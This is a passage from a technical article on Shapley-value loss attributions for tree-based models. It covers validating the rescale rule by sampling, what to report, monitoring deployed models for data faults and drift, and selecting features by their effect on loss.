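Sampling methods are too slow to run on every case but fast enough for a few dozen. In TruEra's benchmark, KernelSHAP took 2.4 seconds per case with 500 references, so 30 cases would take just over a minute. Permutation sampling with 1,000 orders would need about 10 million model calls for 30 of the kidney patients.

A reasonable procedure is:

1. Choose a fixed set of reference rows and use exactly the same rows for both methods.
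2. Draw 30 or more cases at random. Add some with very large losses, or with large output attributions of opposite signs, and report these separately.
3. Compute the rescaled attributions and the sampled attributions of the loss for each case.
4. Repeat the sampling with different random seeds to measure its noise.
5. Compare the signs and the ranking of the main features, as well as the average and the largest error.

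For an XGBoost classifier, the sampled log-loss attributions for a case `x_i` with label `y_i` take only a few lines of Python:

```python
def log_loss(Z, y):
    f = model.predict(Z, output_margin=True)   # log-odds
    return np.logaddexp(0, f) - y * f

check = shap.KernelExplainer(
    lambda Z: log_loss(Z, y_i), background)
values = check.shap_values(x_i, nsamples=5000, l1_reg=0)
```

The last setting turns off regularization, which can shrink small attributions to zero. Chen, Lundberg and Lee suspected that KernelSHAP's default regularization was one reason its results differed on some images. Lundberg and colleagues found that regularization didn't help on their kidney data.

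Lundberg and colleagues also set a strict standard for sampling noise, counting estimates as low-variance when the standard deviation between repeated runs was below 1% of the tenth-largest feature's impact. A check of the rescale rule can tolerate more noise, provided it is well below the differences that would matter. Lundberg and colleagues reported the largest error as well as the average, which is sensible with 333 features because the average can hide a serious error in one. They also warn that IME can be biased when it gives extra samples to the features that vary most, so equal sampling is a safer standard of comparison.

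If the two methods disagree, the cause may be a difference in set-up. Sarpong and Commey suggest checking first that both methods explain the same quantity and group the features in the same way, then comparing their value functions and baselines. The last step is to measure each method's approximation error by running it with a larger budget. With losses, a common mismatch would be using one method to explain the average loss and the other to explain the loss of the average prediction.

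A few dozen cases can show the typical error but can't rule out rare failures. If 30 random cases show no wrong signs among the main features, such errors could still affect up to about 10% of all cases, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 cases without an error.

### Checking the references

Some problems are easier to find by looking at one reference at a time. An analyst can run the explainer on the raw output with a single background row and calculate

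$$\frac{|f(x) - f(b)|}{\sum_i |\phi_i(f, x, b)|}$$

This ratio is 1 when all the contributions have the same sign and close to 0 when they nearly cancel. It is 0 in the example with contributions of +3 and −3, and 0.04 in the example with +6 and −5.5. A threshold of 0.1 would flag both, although nobody has tested what threshold works best. Checking only the difference in outputs would also flag harmless references. For example, if a reference reaches the same leaf as the case in every tree, the outputs are equal but there is nothing to attribute.

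For the flagged references, the analyst can replace the rule's attributions with sampled ones and then average over all references. Flagging doesn't catch every error. In the interaction example, the ratio is 2/3, but the rule still gives one feature the wrong sign. When the output is a probability, any attribution above 1 or below −1 for a single reference must also be wrong.

The number of references is worth varying too. If the attributions change a lot between one random set of 100 rows and another, the background is too small. If they are stable but differ from the sampled values, the rule is probably the cause. Adding references reduces the random variation but not the rule's bias, so in SHAP's squashing example, a background a hundred times larger with the same proportions would give the same error.

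SHAP uses at most 100 background rows by default, so supplying 5,000 rows instead of 500 may change nothing unless the user raises that limit. The limit is the `max_samples` setting of `shap.maskers.Independent`, SHAP's standard container for background data.

### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use feature attributions, covering the question, the method and the evidence. The table applies the checklist to log-loss attributions from the rescale rule.

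| Item | What to report | For log-loss attributions |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Model and explained quantity | the log loss, where the labels came from, and whether results are for single cases or averages |
| R2 | Features, grouping and display | any grouped features, and whether the values are signed or absolute |
| R3 | Reference data | which rows, and how many the software actually used |
| R4 | Value function | interventional, average loss |
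| R5 | Coalition strategy | TreeSHAP for the raw output, then the rescale rule for each reference, including how it treats 0/0 |
| R6 | Properties satisfied | the sum is exact, but features that affect the loss equally may get different shares |
| R7 | Approximation error | differences from sampling, the number of cases checked, random seeds and sampling noise |
| R8 | Sanity checks | whether attributions change when the model's parameters or the training labels are randomized |
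| R9 | Faithfulness and stability | for example, how the loss changes when top-ranked features are replaced, and how attributions change with small changes to the inputs |
| R10 | Known failure modes | correlated features, interactions and nearly equal outputs |

The checklist is a proposal rather than an established standard, and one of its examples overlooks the rescale rule. Sarpong and Commey describe TreeSHAP attributions for a boosted model's probability of default and fill in R7 as "exact computation; no sampling error". That would be correct for the log-odds, but most boosted classifiers add up log-odds, so SHAP's probability attributions for them are approximate. A better entry would name the rescale rule and give its measured error and the number of cases compared.

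## Monitoring a deployed model with loss attributions

A deployed model's average loss shows whether its predictions are getting worse, but not which features are responsible. Loss attributions divide that average among the features, so an engineer can plot each feature's contribution over time and see which ones have started to raise the loss. Calculating the loss requires the true outcomes, so this method works best when they are known soon after the prediction, as with the length of an operation.

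### The monitoring procedure

Lundberg and colleagues proposed monitoring models this way in 2019. In practice, it takes five steps:

1. Choose the background data once and keep them fixed. Set aside a comparison period of labelled cases that the model did not see in training, because its loss on training cases is misleadingly low.
2. When a label arrives, match it to the feature values that the model received when it made the prediction. If someone has corrected those values since, the corrected ones would hide the fault.
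3. Compute the case's loss attributions, and average each feature's attributions over a moving window, such as the last 1,000 cases.
4. Plot the averages and test whether each one differs from its value in the comparison period.
5. If a feature has changed, find the affected cases and trace the feature back to its source.

By the sum property, the change in average loss between the two periods splits exactly into a change in the average baseline loss and a change for each feature:

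$$\Delta\bar{\ell} = \Delta\bar{\ell}_{\text{baseline}} + \sum_i \Delta\bar{\phi}_i$$

The baseline needs its own line on the plot because it depends on the labels. In the loan example, the baseline is 0.74 for defaulters and 1.14 for repayers, so a rise in the default rate from 20% to 40% lowers the average baseline from 1.06 to 0.98 even though the model hasn't changed. The features' attributions also depend on the label, so plotting defaulters and repayers separately is safer.

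For the last step, *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) distinguishes two reasons a variable might change. One is that something upstream of it changed while the link between them stayed the same, as when users of a service become less active because more of them are young. The other is that the link changed, for example because a failed processing job now produces empty values. Checking each upstream variable in turn shows where the change began.

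### The hospital study

Lundberg and colleagues tried this on 147,000 procedures recorded at two large hospitals between June 2012 and May 2016. Their model predicted how long a patient would spend in the operating room from 2,185 features known before surgery, including diagnosis codes, the type and location of the procedure, and words from free-text notes. They trained it on the first year of data and ran it on the next three years to simulate deployment.

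They introduced the first fault deliberately. To imitate a coding error, they exchanged the codes for rooms 6 and 13 in the last third of the data. The swap was not visible in the model's squared error, averaged over the nearest 1,000 procedures. But the average loss attribution of the feature for room 6 moved from negative to positive, meaning that a feature that had been improving the predictions was now making them worse.

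The other two problems were already in the data, but nobody had noticed them during cleaning. Soon after the simulated deployment began, the loss attribution for general anesthesia rose sharply for a while. Lundberg and colleagues traced this to procedures at one hospital where the field for the type of anesthesia was blank. The record system normally filled in "general anesthesia" when staff completed a particular note, but a temporary configuration problem had stopped it from doing so.

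The third problem was a gradual change in the procedures. One feature marked patients having an ablation for atrial fibrillation, a treatment that destroys small areas of heart tissue to correct an irregular heartbeat. At first this feature lowered the loss, but it became steadily less useful and was raising the loss by the end. The hospital had started using a catheter that freezes the tissue, which is faster than burning it point by point. Better burning catheters and specialised technicians also saved time. The model had learned from the older, slower procedures, so it now overestimated how long they would take.

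Lundberg and colleagues tested this trend with a t-test comparing ablations among the first 30,000 procedures of the deployment period with those among the last 60,000, which gave P = 5.4 × 10<sup>−19</sup>. They ran the test after seeing the plot, so this P-value overstates the evidence. But multiplying it by 2,185, to allow for picking the most striking feature, still gives about 10<sup>−15</sup>.

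### How the total loss hides a fault

A small example shows why the room swap did not show up in the total loss. Suppose a model predicts 120 minutes for procedures in room 6 and 100 minutes for all others, and both are the correct averages. The reference sample is a procedure in a room other than room 6. The table gives the loss attribution of the room 6 feature for a typical procedure in each room.

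| Actual room | Actual duration | Prediction before the swap | Attribution before | Prediction after the swap | Attribution after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 120 | 120 | −400 | 100 | 0 |
| 13 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 120 | +400 |

The swap raises the squared error by 400 for each of the two procedures. The whole increase of 800 goes to the room 6 feature, whose total attribution rises from −400 to +400.

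Now suppose each room hosts 10 of every 1,000 procedures, and actual durations vary around their averages with a standard deviation of 40 minutes. The swap raises the average squared error by 8, which is too small to detect because the average over 1,000 procedures has a standard error of about 72.

The average attribution of the room 6 feature also rises by 8, but its standard error is only about 5. The 990 procedures recorded in other rooms match the reference on this feature, so their attributions are exactly zero and add no noise. Over 10,000 procedures, the rise is 5 standard errors for the feature's attribution but still only about a third of a standard error for the total loss.

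If one feature starts to raise the loss while another becomes more useful, the two changes may cancel and leave the total loss flat, but the features' loss attributions will move in opposite directions.

### False alarms and simpler checks

The hospital study doesn't report how often this kind of monitoring would raise false alarms, which is a serious gap for a model with 2,185 features. Testing every feature once a week at the 1% level would produce about 22 false alarms a week, or about 3,400 over three years. Keeping the chance of any false alarm in three years below 1% would require a P-value threshold of about 3 × 10<sup>−8</sup>.

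The atrial fibrillation trend would easily pass that threshold, but smaller faults would take longer to detect. Detecting the room swap in the example above would typically take about 12,000 procedures, or four months at the rate in the hospital data. Real P-values are also less reliable than in this calculation, because procedures by the same surgical team tend to have similar errors.

Lundberg and colleagues also didn't compare their method with monitoring the distribution of each input, which takes less computation and needs no labels. They argue that input monitoring produces false alarms and misses, and that it couldn't detect a swap between two rooms that are used equally often. These claims are plausible, but they didn't test them. A simple count of missing values would probably have caught the blank anesthesia fields.

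The study shows that loss attributions can reveal real faults that the total loss hides, but not how many faults they would miss or how much work the false alarms would cause.

### Kilograms recoded as pounds

*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* tests a different planted fault and shows a limitation of the method. Chen, Lundberg and Lee trained a boosted-tree model to predict mortality, using five cycles of a US health survey from 1999 to 2008. They tested it on the next three cycles, from 2009 to 2014. In the last two, they converted people's weights from kilograms to pounds, so a recorded weight of 70 became 154.

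The output attributions for weight were skewed in the two faulty cycles, but they followed the same general shape as in the training data. The fault would have been hard to see if the points had not been coloured by survey cycle. In the loss attributions, the fault was clear among people who had died, but not among those who had survived. Many of the people who had died had a loss attribution for weight larger than the model's expected loss.

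The difference arises because the model treated higher weight as protective. The wrong units lowered the predicted risk for everyone, which made the predictions worse for people who died but better for people who survived. The two effects differ in size. Suppose the fault lowers someone's log-odds of death from −1 to −2, which lowers the predicted risk from 27% to 12%. The log loss rises by 0.81 if the person dies but falls by only 0.19 if they survive.

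If 27% of such people die, as the correct prediction implies, the average loss rises by only 0.08, because the small decreases in loss for survivors offset more than half of the increase for those who die. This is another reason to plot each label separately. Here too, checking the inputs would have been enough to reveal the problem, since the average recorded weight more than doubled.

The paper also examines a real change in the survey's blood lead data. The paper's loss attributions come from the rescale rule, so engineers should confirm any surprising change by sampling before acting on it.

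### When labels are late or missing

Some outcomes take longer to observe than others. A lender can learn of a default within months, but may not know for years whether a borrower has repaid in full. The first labels for a group of recent loans therefore come mostly from defaulters, which distorts the average loss attributions. The lender can avoid this by waiting until every loan in the group has had the same time to default, and counting those that haven't defaulted as repaid so far.

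In the meantime, an engineer can monitor the output attributions, which need no labels. Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, calls a change in their distribution an "explanation shift" and detects it as follows:

1. Compute output attributions for held-out cases from the training period and for new cases.
2. Train a second classifier, usually a logistic regression, to tell from the attributions whether a case is old or new.
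3. Measure the classifier's AUC on cases it hasn't seen. This is the probability that it ranks a random new case above a random old one, so 0.5 means it can't tell them apart.
4. If the AUC is well above 0.5, use the classifier's coefficients to see which features' attributions have changed.

Monitoring attributions ignores changes in inputs that the model doesn't use, because their attributions stay at zero. It can also detect changes that don't affect the distribution of predictions. For example, suppose a model adds two features, one ranging from 0 to 1 and the other from 1 to 2. If the features swap ranges, the distribution of predictions stays the same, but both features' attributions change.

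In one test, Mougan Navarro trained boosted trees on the product of two independent features, then drew new data in which the features had a correlation of 0.2. With 50,000 cases in each sample, Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) tests, which compare two distributions, detected no change in either feature (P = 0.33 and 0.60). The same tests on the two features' attributions gave P-values below 10<sup>−147</sup>. But monitoring the predictions alone should have revealed the same change, because each attribution is half of the prediction when a model multiplies two independent features that average zero.

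Two further tests compared the method with alternatives. In the first, the correlation between two features gradually increased. In the second, which used US income data, an ethnic group absent from the training data made up a growing share of the new cases. The table shows each indicator's correlation with the size of the change, where 1 is perfect. The figures for the unseen group are for an XGBoost model.

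| What the indicator compares | Correlated features | Unseen group |
|---|---|---|
| Output attributions, with a classifier | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Predictions, by the distance between distributions | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Predictions, with a classifier | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Inputs, with a classifier | 0.18 | 0.95 |
| Inputs, with KS tests | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Output attributions did well in both tests, but monitoring the predictions was nearly as good. The main advantage of attributions is that they also show which features are involved. Mougan Navarro trained models on 2014 census data from California and applied them to 2018 data from each state and Puerto Rico. For a model of income, California had changed least and Puerto Rico differed most, mainly because of the place-of-birth feature. For a model of commuting time, Kansas differed most, so the same change in population can affect two models very differently.

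Mougan Navarro states that the method can't predict a loss of performance or detect a change in how the features relate to the outcome. The atrial fibrillation problem was such a change. The procedures got shorter, but the patients' records could look the same as before, in which case the model's outputs and their attributions would not change. Once new labels arrive, an engineer can train a second model on them and compare its attributions with the original model's.

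The table compares three kinds of monitoring on the faults described above. Only the results for loss attributions and for the output attributions of weight come from experiments. The others follow from how each method works.

| Fault | Distribution of each input | Output attributions | Loss attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped rooms, used equally often | hidden | visible only if the rooms' patients or procedures differ | visible |
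| Blank anesthesia fields | visible | visible | visible |
| Faster atrial fibrillation procedures | hidden | hidden | visible |
| Weight in pounds | visible | visible but easy to overlook | visible for people who died |

### Estimating the damage before labels arrive

In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) estimate how much accuracy a model has lost before new labels are available. They recreate current conditions using older cases with known outcomes. If a database fault has left 60% of recent customers without a recorded age, they delete ages from the old cases until the same share is missing. They also reweight the old cases to match the current mix of customers, using only features that the fault hasn't affected. They then use the model's performance on these altered cases as the estimate.

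They distinguish the two kinds of change because both can look the same in the data. In their main example, a music service predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded listening can fall because people listen less, which makes them more likely to leave, or because a fault has replaced their activity with zeros, which doesn't affect their likelihood of leaving. When behaviour had changed, reweighting alone estimated the model's F1 score, a common measure of a classifier's accuracy, to within 0.01. When the data were faulty, its error was 0.16, compared with 0.09 from assuming that nothing had changed.

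Combining both steps usually gave the best estimates. For faults in how the subscription features were calculated, its average error in estimating the F1 score was 0.076, compared with 0.102 for reweighting on all features and 0.113 for assuming no change. But for missing data in a loan-default model, assuming no change was slightly more accurate.

The same approach can estimate how much each repair would help. Leest and colleagues simulated twelve weeks of monitoring with five faults and a 37-day wait for labels. In week 6, a fault had removed the profile data of many subscribers, but restoring the data would have helped little. In week 9, correcting a mistake in monetary units would have helped most. The method identified this as the most helpful repair but underestimated its benefit. Without reweighting, it would have predicted that the repair would do slight harm.

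In week 8, the model's performance fell sharply and the share of subscribers leaving nearly doubled. The planted faults had not caused this fall, and the method didn't detect it. The method can only recreate faults that the engineers have identified, and it assumes that similar customers still behave as they used to.

### Attributing a drop in performance to its causes

Loss attributions identify the feature through which a problem affects the model, but that may not be enough to decide what to do. For the anesthesia feature, the record system needed repair, while the atrial fibrillation feature was correct and the model needed retraining. Several recent methods attribute a change to its causes instead of to features.

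*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) starts by splitting a change in average loss into two parts. The first is the change that would have occurred if only the mix of cases had changed, and the second comes from changes in outcomes among similar cases. Suppose short operations have an average loss of 1 and long ones 4. The share of long operations then rises from 20% to 30%, and their average loss rises to 5. The overall average goes from 1.6 to 2.2. The new mix alone would have raised it to 1.9, so each part accounts for 0.3.

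The method then looks for subgroups with large drops in performance and for the variables that explain them. An expert sets the smallest subgroup and the smallest change that matter, which helps to avoid investigating trivial differences. The method needs labels from both periods. On the atrial fibrillation data, it should attribute most of the drop in performance to changed outcomes, which would suggest retraining the model.

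*A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) applies similar reasoning to credit scoring. Lenders often judge a scorecard by its KS statistic, which measures how well the scores separate borrowers who default from those who repay. When the statistic falls too far, the framework first tests whether a change in the mix of borrowers explains the fall, then whether a shift in their characteristics does. It attributes the rest of the fall to the model itself, though a data fault that the earlier steps missed could also contribute.

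*ShapShift* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) uses Shapley values to explain a change in a model's average prediction. The players are changes in proportions of the population instead of features. For example, one player might be the share of employed applicants who earn less than $50,000, and adding it to the coalition moves that share from its old value to its new one. In one example, a model's average predicted house price was $60,400 higher in high-income areas than in low-income ones. Two proportions accounted for over half of the difference. More houses in the high-income areas had over six rooms, and fewer of these large houses had more than one bedroom. The method needs no labels, but it can't show whether the new predictions are wrong.

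| Method | What it explains | What it attributes the change to | Needs recent labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss attributions | average loss | features | yes |
| *Who experiences large model decay and why?* | change in performance | mix of cases or changed outcomes, then subgroups and variables | yes |
| *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* | fall in a scorecard's KS statistic | composition, borrowers' characteristics, or the model | yes |
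| Leest and colleagues | estimated performance and the gain from each repair | population change and known data faults | no |
| Bewley and colleagues | change in the average prediction | proportions of subgroups | no |

These methods complement loss attributions. An engineer could use loss attributions to find the feature that changed, then check whether the cause is a data fault, a different mix of cases or a change in outcomes. No study has yet compared them on the same faults.

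A model retrained on new data may do worse on the original population than the model it replaces. *TRACE* (2026) attributes the change in error on that population to the shift in the data, the difference between the old and new models, and how well each model generalizes beyond its training sample. In tests on synthetic data and images, a score based on the first two closely tracked the loss of performance, so engineers could use it to decide whether to deploy the retrained model.

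## Finding faults in a model and its features with loss attributions

A model can rely heavily on a feature that makes its predictions worse. KDnuggets' *Your Features Are Important?* gives the example of a data scientist who accidentally leaves the customer number among a model's inputs. If the model uses the number to memorize its training data, the number will have large output attributions for new customers too, although it carries no information about them. Finding such features requires labelled data.

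### Same output attribution, opposite effect on the loss

*LLpowershap* (Madakkatel and Hyppönen, 2024) compares two cases with identical features. One is in the training data with a wrong label, which the model has fitted by using an irrelevant feature. The other is a new case with the correct label. Suppose the irrelevant feature raises the log-odds from 0 to 2, and no other feature differs from the reference.

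| Case | Label | Output attribution | Log-loss attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training case | 1 (wrong) | 2 | −0.57 |
| New case | 0 (correct) | 2 | +1.43 |

The output attribution is the same in both cases. The loss attribution reveals the fault only on the new case, so engineers looking for harmful features should use data the model was not trained on.

Hentschel (2026), in *Feature Importance for Model Fit*, measured how far the two kinds of importance can diverge. He trained a logistic regression on half of a census income dataset and ranked the features on the other half, once by output attributions and once by his own method, which divides up the reduction in loss as all the features move together from a baseline to their actual values. The rank correlation was 0.86, where 1 means identical rankings. He then flipped randomly chosen labels in the second half without changing the model.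 The correlation fell by about half when he flipped 9% of the labels, and to zero at 17%.

When a model predicts well, output attributions are a reasonable guide to which features help it. They become less reliable as its predictions get worse, which is when engineers most need to find faults.

### Blood lead in the health survey

*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* gives a real example from the same survey data as the planted weight fault. The mortality model had a much higher loss on the later survey data than on its training data. Blood lead's output attributions had a similar shape in both periods, but its loss attributions were much higher in the later one.

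Chen, Lundberg and Lee checked this by running the model on altered data. In each period, they took the ten people with the largest loss attributions for blood lead and replaced their blood lead with the average of the reference samples. The results confirmed that blood lead worsened the predictions more in the later period. They concluded that a shift in blood lead helps to explain the model's higher loss.

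The check is useful because it doesn't depend on the rescale rule's split between features. But it covers only the ten most extreme people in each period, so it doesn't show how much of the overall rise in loss came from blood lead. Also, the model had been fitted to the people in the earlier period, so its loss on them would have been lower even if nothing had changed since. Comparing the later data with people from the earlier period whom the model had not seen would separate overfitting from change over time.

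### The ablation test

Chen, Lundberg and Lee's test of the rescale rule against sampling methods was an ablation test, which removes features in order of their attributions. They also used it to compare loss attributions with output attributions. The preprint of their paper gives the procedure:

1. Compute attributions for 1,000 people from the training data.
2. For each person, replace the feature with the largest positive attribution with that feature's average over the 1,000 people.
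3. Run the model on the altered records and compute the average loss.
4. Repeat with the next feature in each person's ranking, and so on.
5. Do the same for the negative attributions, starting with the most negative.

| Features replaced | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Positive output attributions | rises |
| Negative output attributions | rises |
| Negative loss attributions | rises far more |
| Positive loss attributions | falls |

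Replacing features according to their output attributions raised the loss whether those with positive or negative attributions were replaced first, because both groups contain features that the model needs. Loss attributions separated the features that helped each prediction from those that hurt it. But this doesn't provide a way to improve the model, because choosing which features to replace requires knowing each person's outcome.

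The comparison also included LIME, which fits a linear model to the results for altered copies of a case. Like IME and KernelSHAP, LIME was about 100 times slower than the rescale rule and worse at finding the features that lower the loss.

Ablation checks only the signs and order of the attributions, so values of −3.5 and −0.5 get the same score as −100 and −0.01. Exact Shapley values can also do worse than incorrect attributions at the start of the test. Suppose features 1 and 2 are duplicates, either of which is enough to lower the loss by 6, and feature 3 separately lowers it by 2. The exact attributions are −3, −3 and −2, so the test replaces one of the duplicates first. The loss doesn't change, because the other duplicate is still there. If an incorrect method ranked feature 3 first, the test would replace that feature first and the loss would rise by 2.

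### Dividing up R² and AUC

Loss attributions averaged over a dataset show how much each feature contributes to a model's accuracy. Jiang and colleagues demonstrate this with their qshap package on 1990 census data for 20,640 small areas of California. They trained an XGBoost model of 50 trees, each at most two tests deep, to predict the median house price from nine features. The model's R² was 0.765.

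| Feature | Share of R² |
|---|---|
| Median income | 0.466 |
| Proximity to the ocean | 0.115 |
| Longitude | 0.067 |
| Latitude | 0.059 |
| Total bedrooms | 0.019 |
| Median age of the housing | 0.017 |
| Population | 0.015 |
| Households | 0.004 |
| Total rooms | 0.002 |

Income accounts for about 61% of the explained variation, and the three location features for another 32%. The package also returns each area's contribution to these figures. Although income is the most useful feature overall, it made the prediction slightly worse in two of the first six areas.

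Jiang and colleagues computed these shares on the training data, so they show what the model learned but not which features would worsen its predictions on new data. The shares are also not exactly the Shapley values of the whole ensemble's R², because the package computes them stage by stage.

*Measuring the Driving Forces of Predictive Performance* (Hué, Hurlin and colleagues, 2022) uses a method called XPER to divide other performance measures, including the AUC, among a model's features. Its baseline is the performance the model would have if the outcome were unrelated to the features, which for the AUC is 0.5. For squared error, XPER uses the average-loss game. In a model of defaults on car loans, a few features explained a surprisingly large part of the AUC, and they were not always the features with the largest output attributions.

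Hué and colleagues then grouped borrowers whose features had similar effects on performance and trained a separate model for each group. These models predicted defaults much more accurately than a single model for all borrowers. But the groups depend on the borrowers' outcomes, so a lender would need some other way to assign a new applicant to a group.

### Selecting features by loss

An early method, *Interpretable feature subset selection* (2020), divides a classifier's training error among the features and selects them by the sign of their shares. Madakkatel and Hyppönen argue against using zero as the threshold for tree models, because trees sometimes use irrelevant features by chance. LLpowershap compares each feature with artificial noise instead:

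1. Add five columns of random numbers to the data, each from a different distribution.
2. Train an XGBoost model on 70% of the cases, using another 10% to decide when to stop training.
3. Compute log-loss attributions on the remaining 20%. Average them for each feature and reverse the sign, so that useful features score above zero.
4. Record each real feature's score and the highest score among the noise columns.
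5. Repeat at least 20 times with new noise and new splits. Keep the features that score significantly higher than the best noise column.

Madakkatel and Hyppönen tested this on simulated data where they knew which features were informative. The table gives their results for 500 features and 5,000 cases. Powershap, shapicant and BorutaShap use output attributions, while the last two methods test each feature separately without training a model. The last column averages over simulations in which between 3% and 90% of the features were informative.

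| Method | Found, of 165 informative features | Found, of 450 informative features | Noise features selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLpowershap | 157 | 244 | 0.88 |
| powershap | 154 | 260 | 3.92 |
| shapicant | 79 | 81 | 1.04 |
| BorutaShap | 67 | 63 | 0.04 |
| Chi-squared test | 106 | 288 | 0 |
| F-test | 100 | 200 | 2.76 |

LLpowershap found about as many informative features as powershap, the most similar method, and selected far fewer noise features. The improvement may not have come from explaining the loss, because LLpowershap also uses unseen data, five noise columns instead of one, and a different statistical test. The extra noise columns clearly mattered, since Madakkatel and Hyppönen found that using loss attributions with only one noise column let through as many as 15 noise features.

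On four real datasets, LLpowershap had the best average rank for predictive accuracy among seven methods, at 2.19. The F-test came second with 2.50 and powershap fourth with 3.56. LLpowershap's lead was statistically significant only over BorutaShap and a simple rule that keeps the top 3% of features. On the largest dataset, with 2,828 features for predicting cancer, LLpowershap took about three and a half hours and powershap just over one.

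Choosing the highest-scoring features is also a problem because some score highly by luck. If an analyst tests 20 independent noise features at the 5% level, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. *Selective Inference for Shapley-Based Feature Selection in Nonlinear Regression Models* (Shida, Shiraishi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for calculating p-values that allow for this selection. The method scores each feature by how much adding it lowers the training loss, averaged with Shapley weights over models fitted to different subsets of features. It then compares a selected feature's effect only with outcomes that would have led to the same selection.

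These p-values are exact if the noise is normally distributed with a known variance. They apply to a particular kind of regression, refitted for every subset of features, so they can't be used directly for the loss attributions of a boosted-tree model. They are also based on the training loss, so a significant feature may not improve predictions on new data.

### The subtraction shortcut

The KDnuggets article, by the data scientist Samuele Mazzanti, proposes a quick way to find harmful features from output attributions alone. It subtracts a feature's attribution from the prediction, recomputes the error and compares it with the original error:

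$$\text{error contribution of } i = \ell\big(f(x), y\big) - \ell\big(f(x) - \phi_i,\, y\big)$$

A positive result is supposed to mean that the model would have done better without the feature. Mazzanti uses the absolute error, but the idea works with any loss.

We can test the shortcut on the two models used earlier to show that output attributions don't determine loss attributions. Both have a baseline of 0, a prediction and label of 2, and output attributions of +3 for A and −1 for B. The additive model predicts 3 with A alone and −1 with B alone. The model with an interaction predicts 4 with A alone and 0 with B alone. The table shows changes in squared error.

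| Model | Method | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | Subtraction shortcut | −9 | −1 | −10 |
| Additive | Adding the feature last | −9 | −1 | −10 |
| Additive | Exact loss attribution | −6 | +2 | −4 |
| With an interaction | Subtraction shortcut | −9 | −1 | −10 |
| With an interaction | Adding the feature last | −4 | −4 | −8 |
| With an interaction | Exact loss attribution | −2 | −2 | −4 |

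For the additive model, the shortcut correctly gives the effect of adding a feature when all the others are already known. This effect is useful, but it isn't the loss attribution. It has the opposite sign for B, and the effects of all the features don't add up to the total change in loss. When the features interact, subtracting a feature's attribution from the model's output no longer gives the output without that feature, so the shortcut gets both the effect and the loss attribution wrong.

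Subtracting a feature's attribution from the prediction also doesn't show what a model retrained without that feature would predict. In Mazzanti's example, the model predicts an income of $53,000 for one person, and the attribution for the person's job is $72,000. The shortcut therefore predicts an income of −$19,000 without the job. A model trained without the job feature would use the other features to make a more sensible prediction.

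The shortcut may still be useful for choosing which features to try removing. Mazzanti tested it on a model that predicted the return on gold over the next 22 days from 120 features. Removing the features with the worst error contributions left 17 features and an average absolute error of 1.94 on the test data. Removing those with the smallest output attributions left 19 features and an error of 2.04.

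This is a 5% improvement on one dataset that was split at random. Returns over 22 days overlap from one day to the next, so the random split put nearly identical cases in the training and test data. A test on later dates or a comparison with exact loss attributions would be more convincing.

### What a positive loss attribution does not show

Removing a feature with a positive loss attribution and retraining may not be the best repair. Hentschel gives the same warning about his own measure. Suppose the outcome equals a feature that is 1 or −1 with equal probability, but the model multiplies the feature by 3. The average squared error is 4, compared with 1 for always predicting the average, so the feature's average loss attribution is +3. Retraining without the feature would lower the error to 1, but retraining with it could lower it to 0. The feature is useful, but the model has learned the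 wrong effect, as with the atrial fibrillation feature in the hospital study. To find out whether a feature is worth keeping, an engineer has to train models with and without it and compare them on new data.

The label may also be wrong. In the loan example, changing the label reverses the signs of both features' loss attributions. If someone recorded the borrower's default as a repayment, both features would look harmful only because of the recording error.

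Even when the label and the model are both right, some predictions will look bad by chance. If a model correctly gives a group of borrowers a 10% risk of default, one in ten will default. For the borrowers who default, the features that lowered the predicted risk will usually have positive loss attributions. Averaging over many cases removes this effect, but doesn't correct for labels that are wrong in a consistent way.

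Loss attributions also can't show which of two correlated features is responsible for a model's loss. Suppose a clinic copies the same faulty blood pressure reading into two columns. According to Madakkatel and Hyppönen, XGBoost uses only one of a set of identical features, while CatBoost uses them all. Loss attributions could therefore assign all, part or none of the resulting loss to the first column, depending on the software. If an engineer deleted the column that XGBoost used and retrained the model, the new model would use the other one.

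Conditional attributions don't solve this problem, because they can also attribute loss to features that the model doesn't use. It is safer to add up the loss attributions of strongly correlated features and investigate them as a group.
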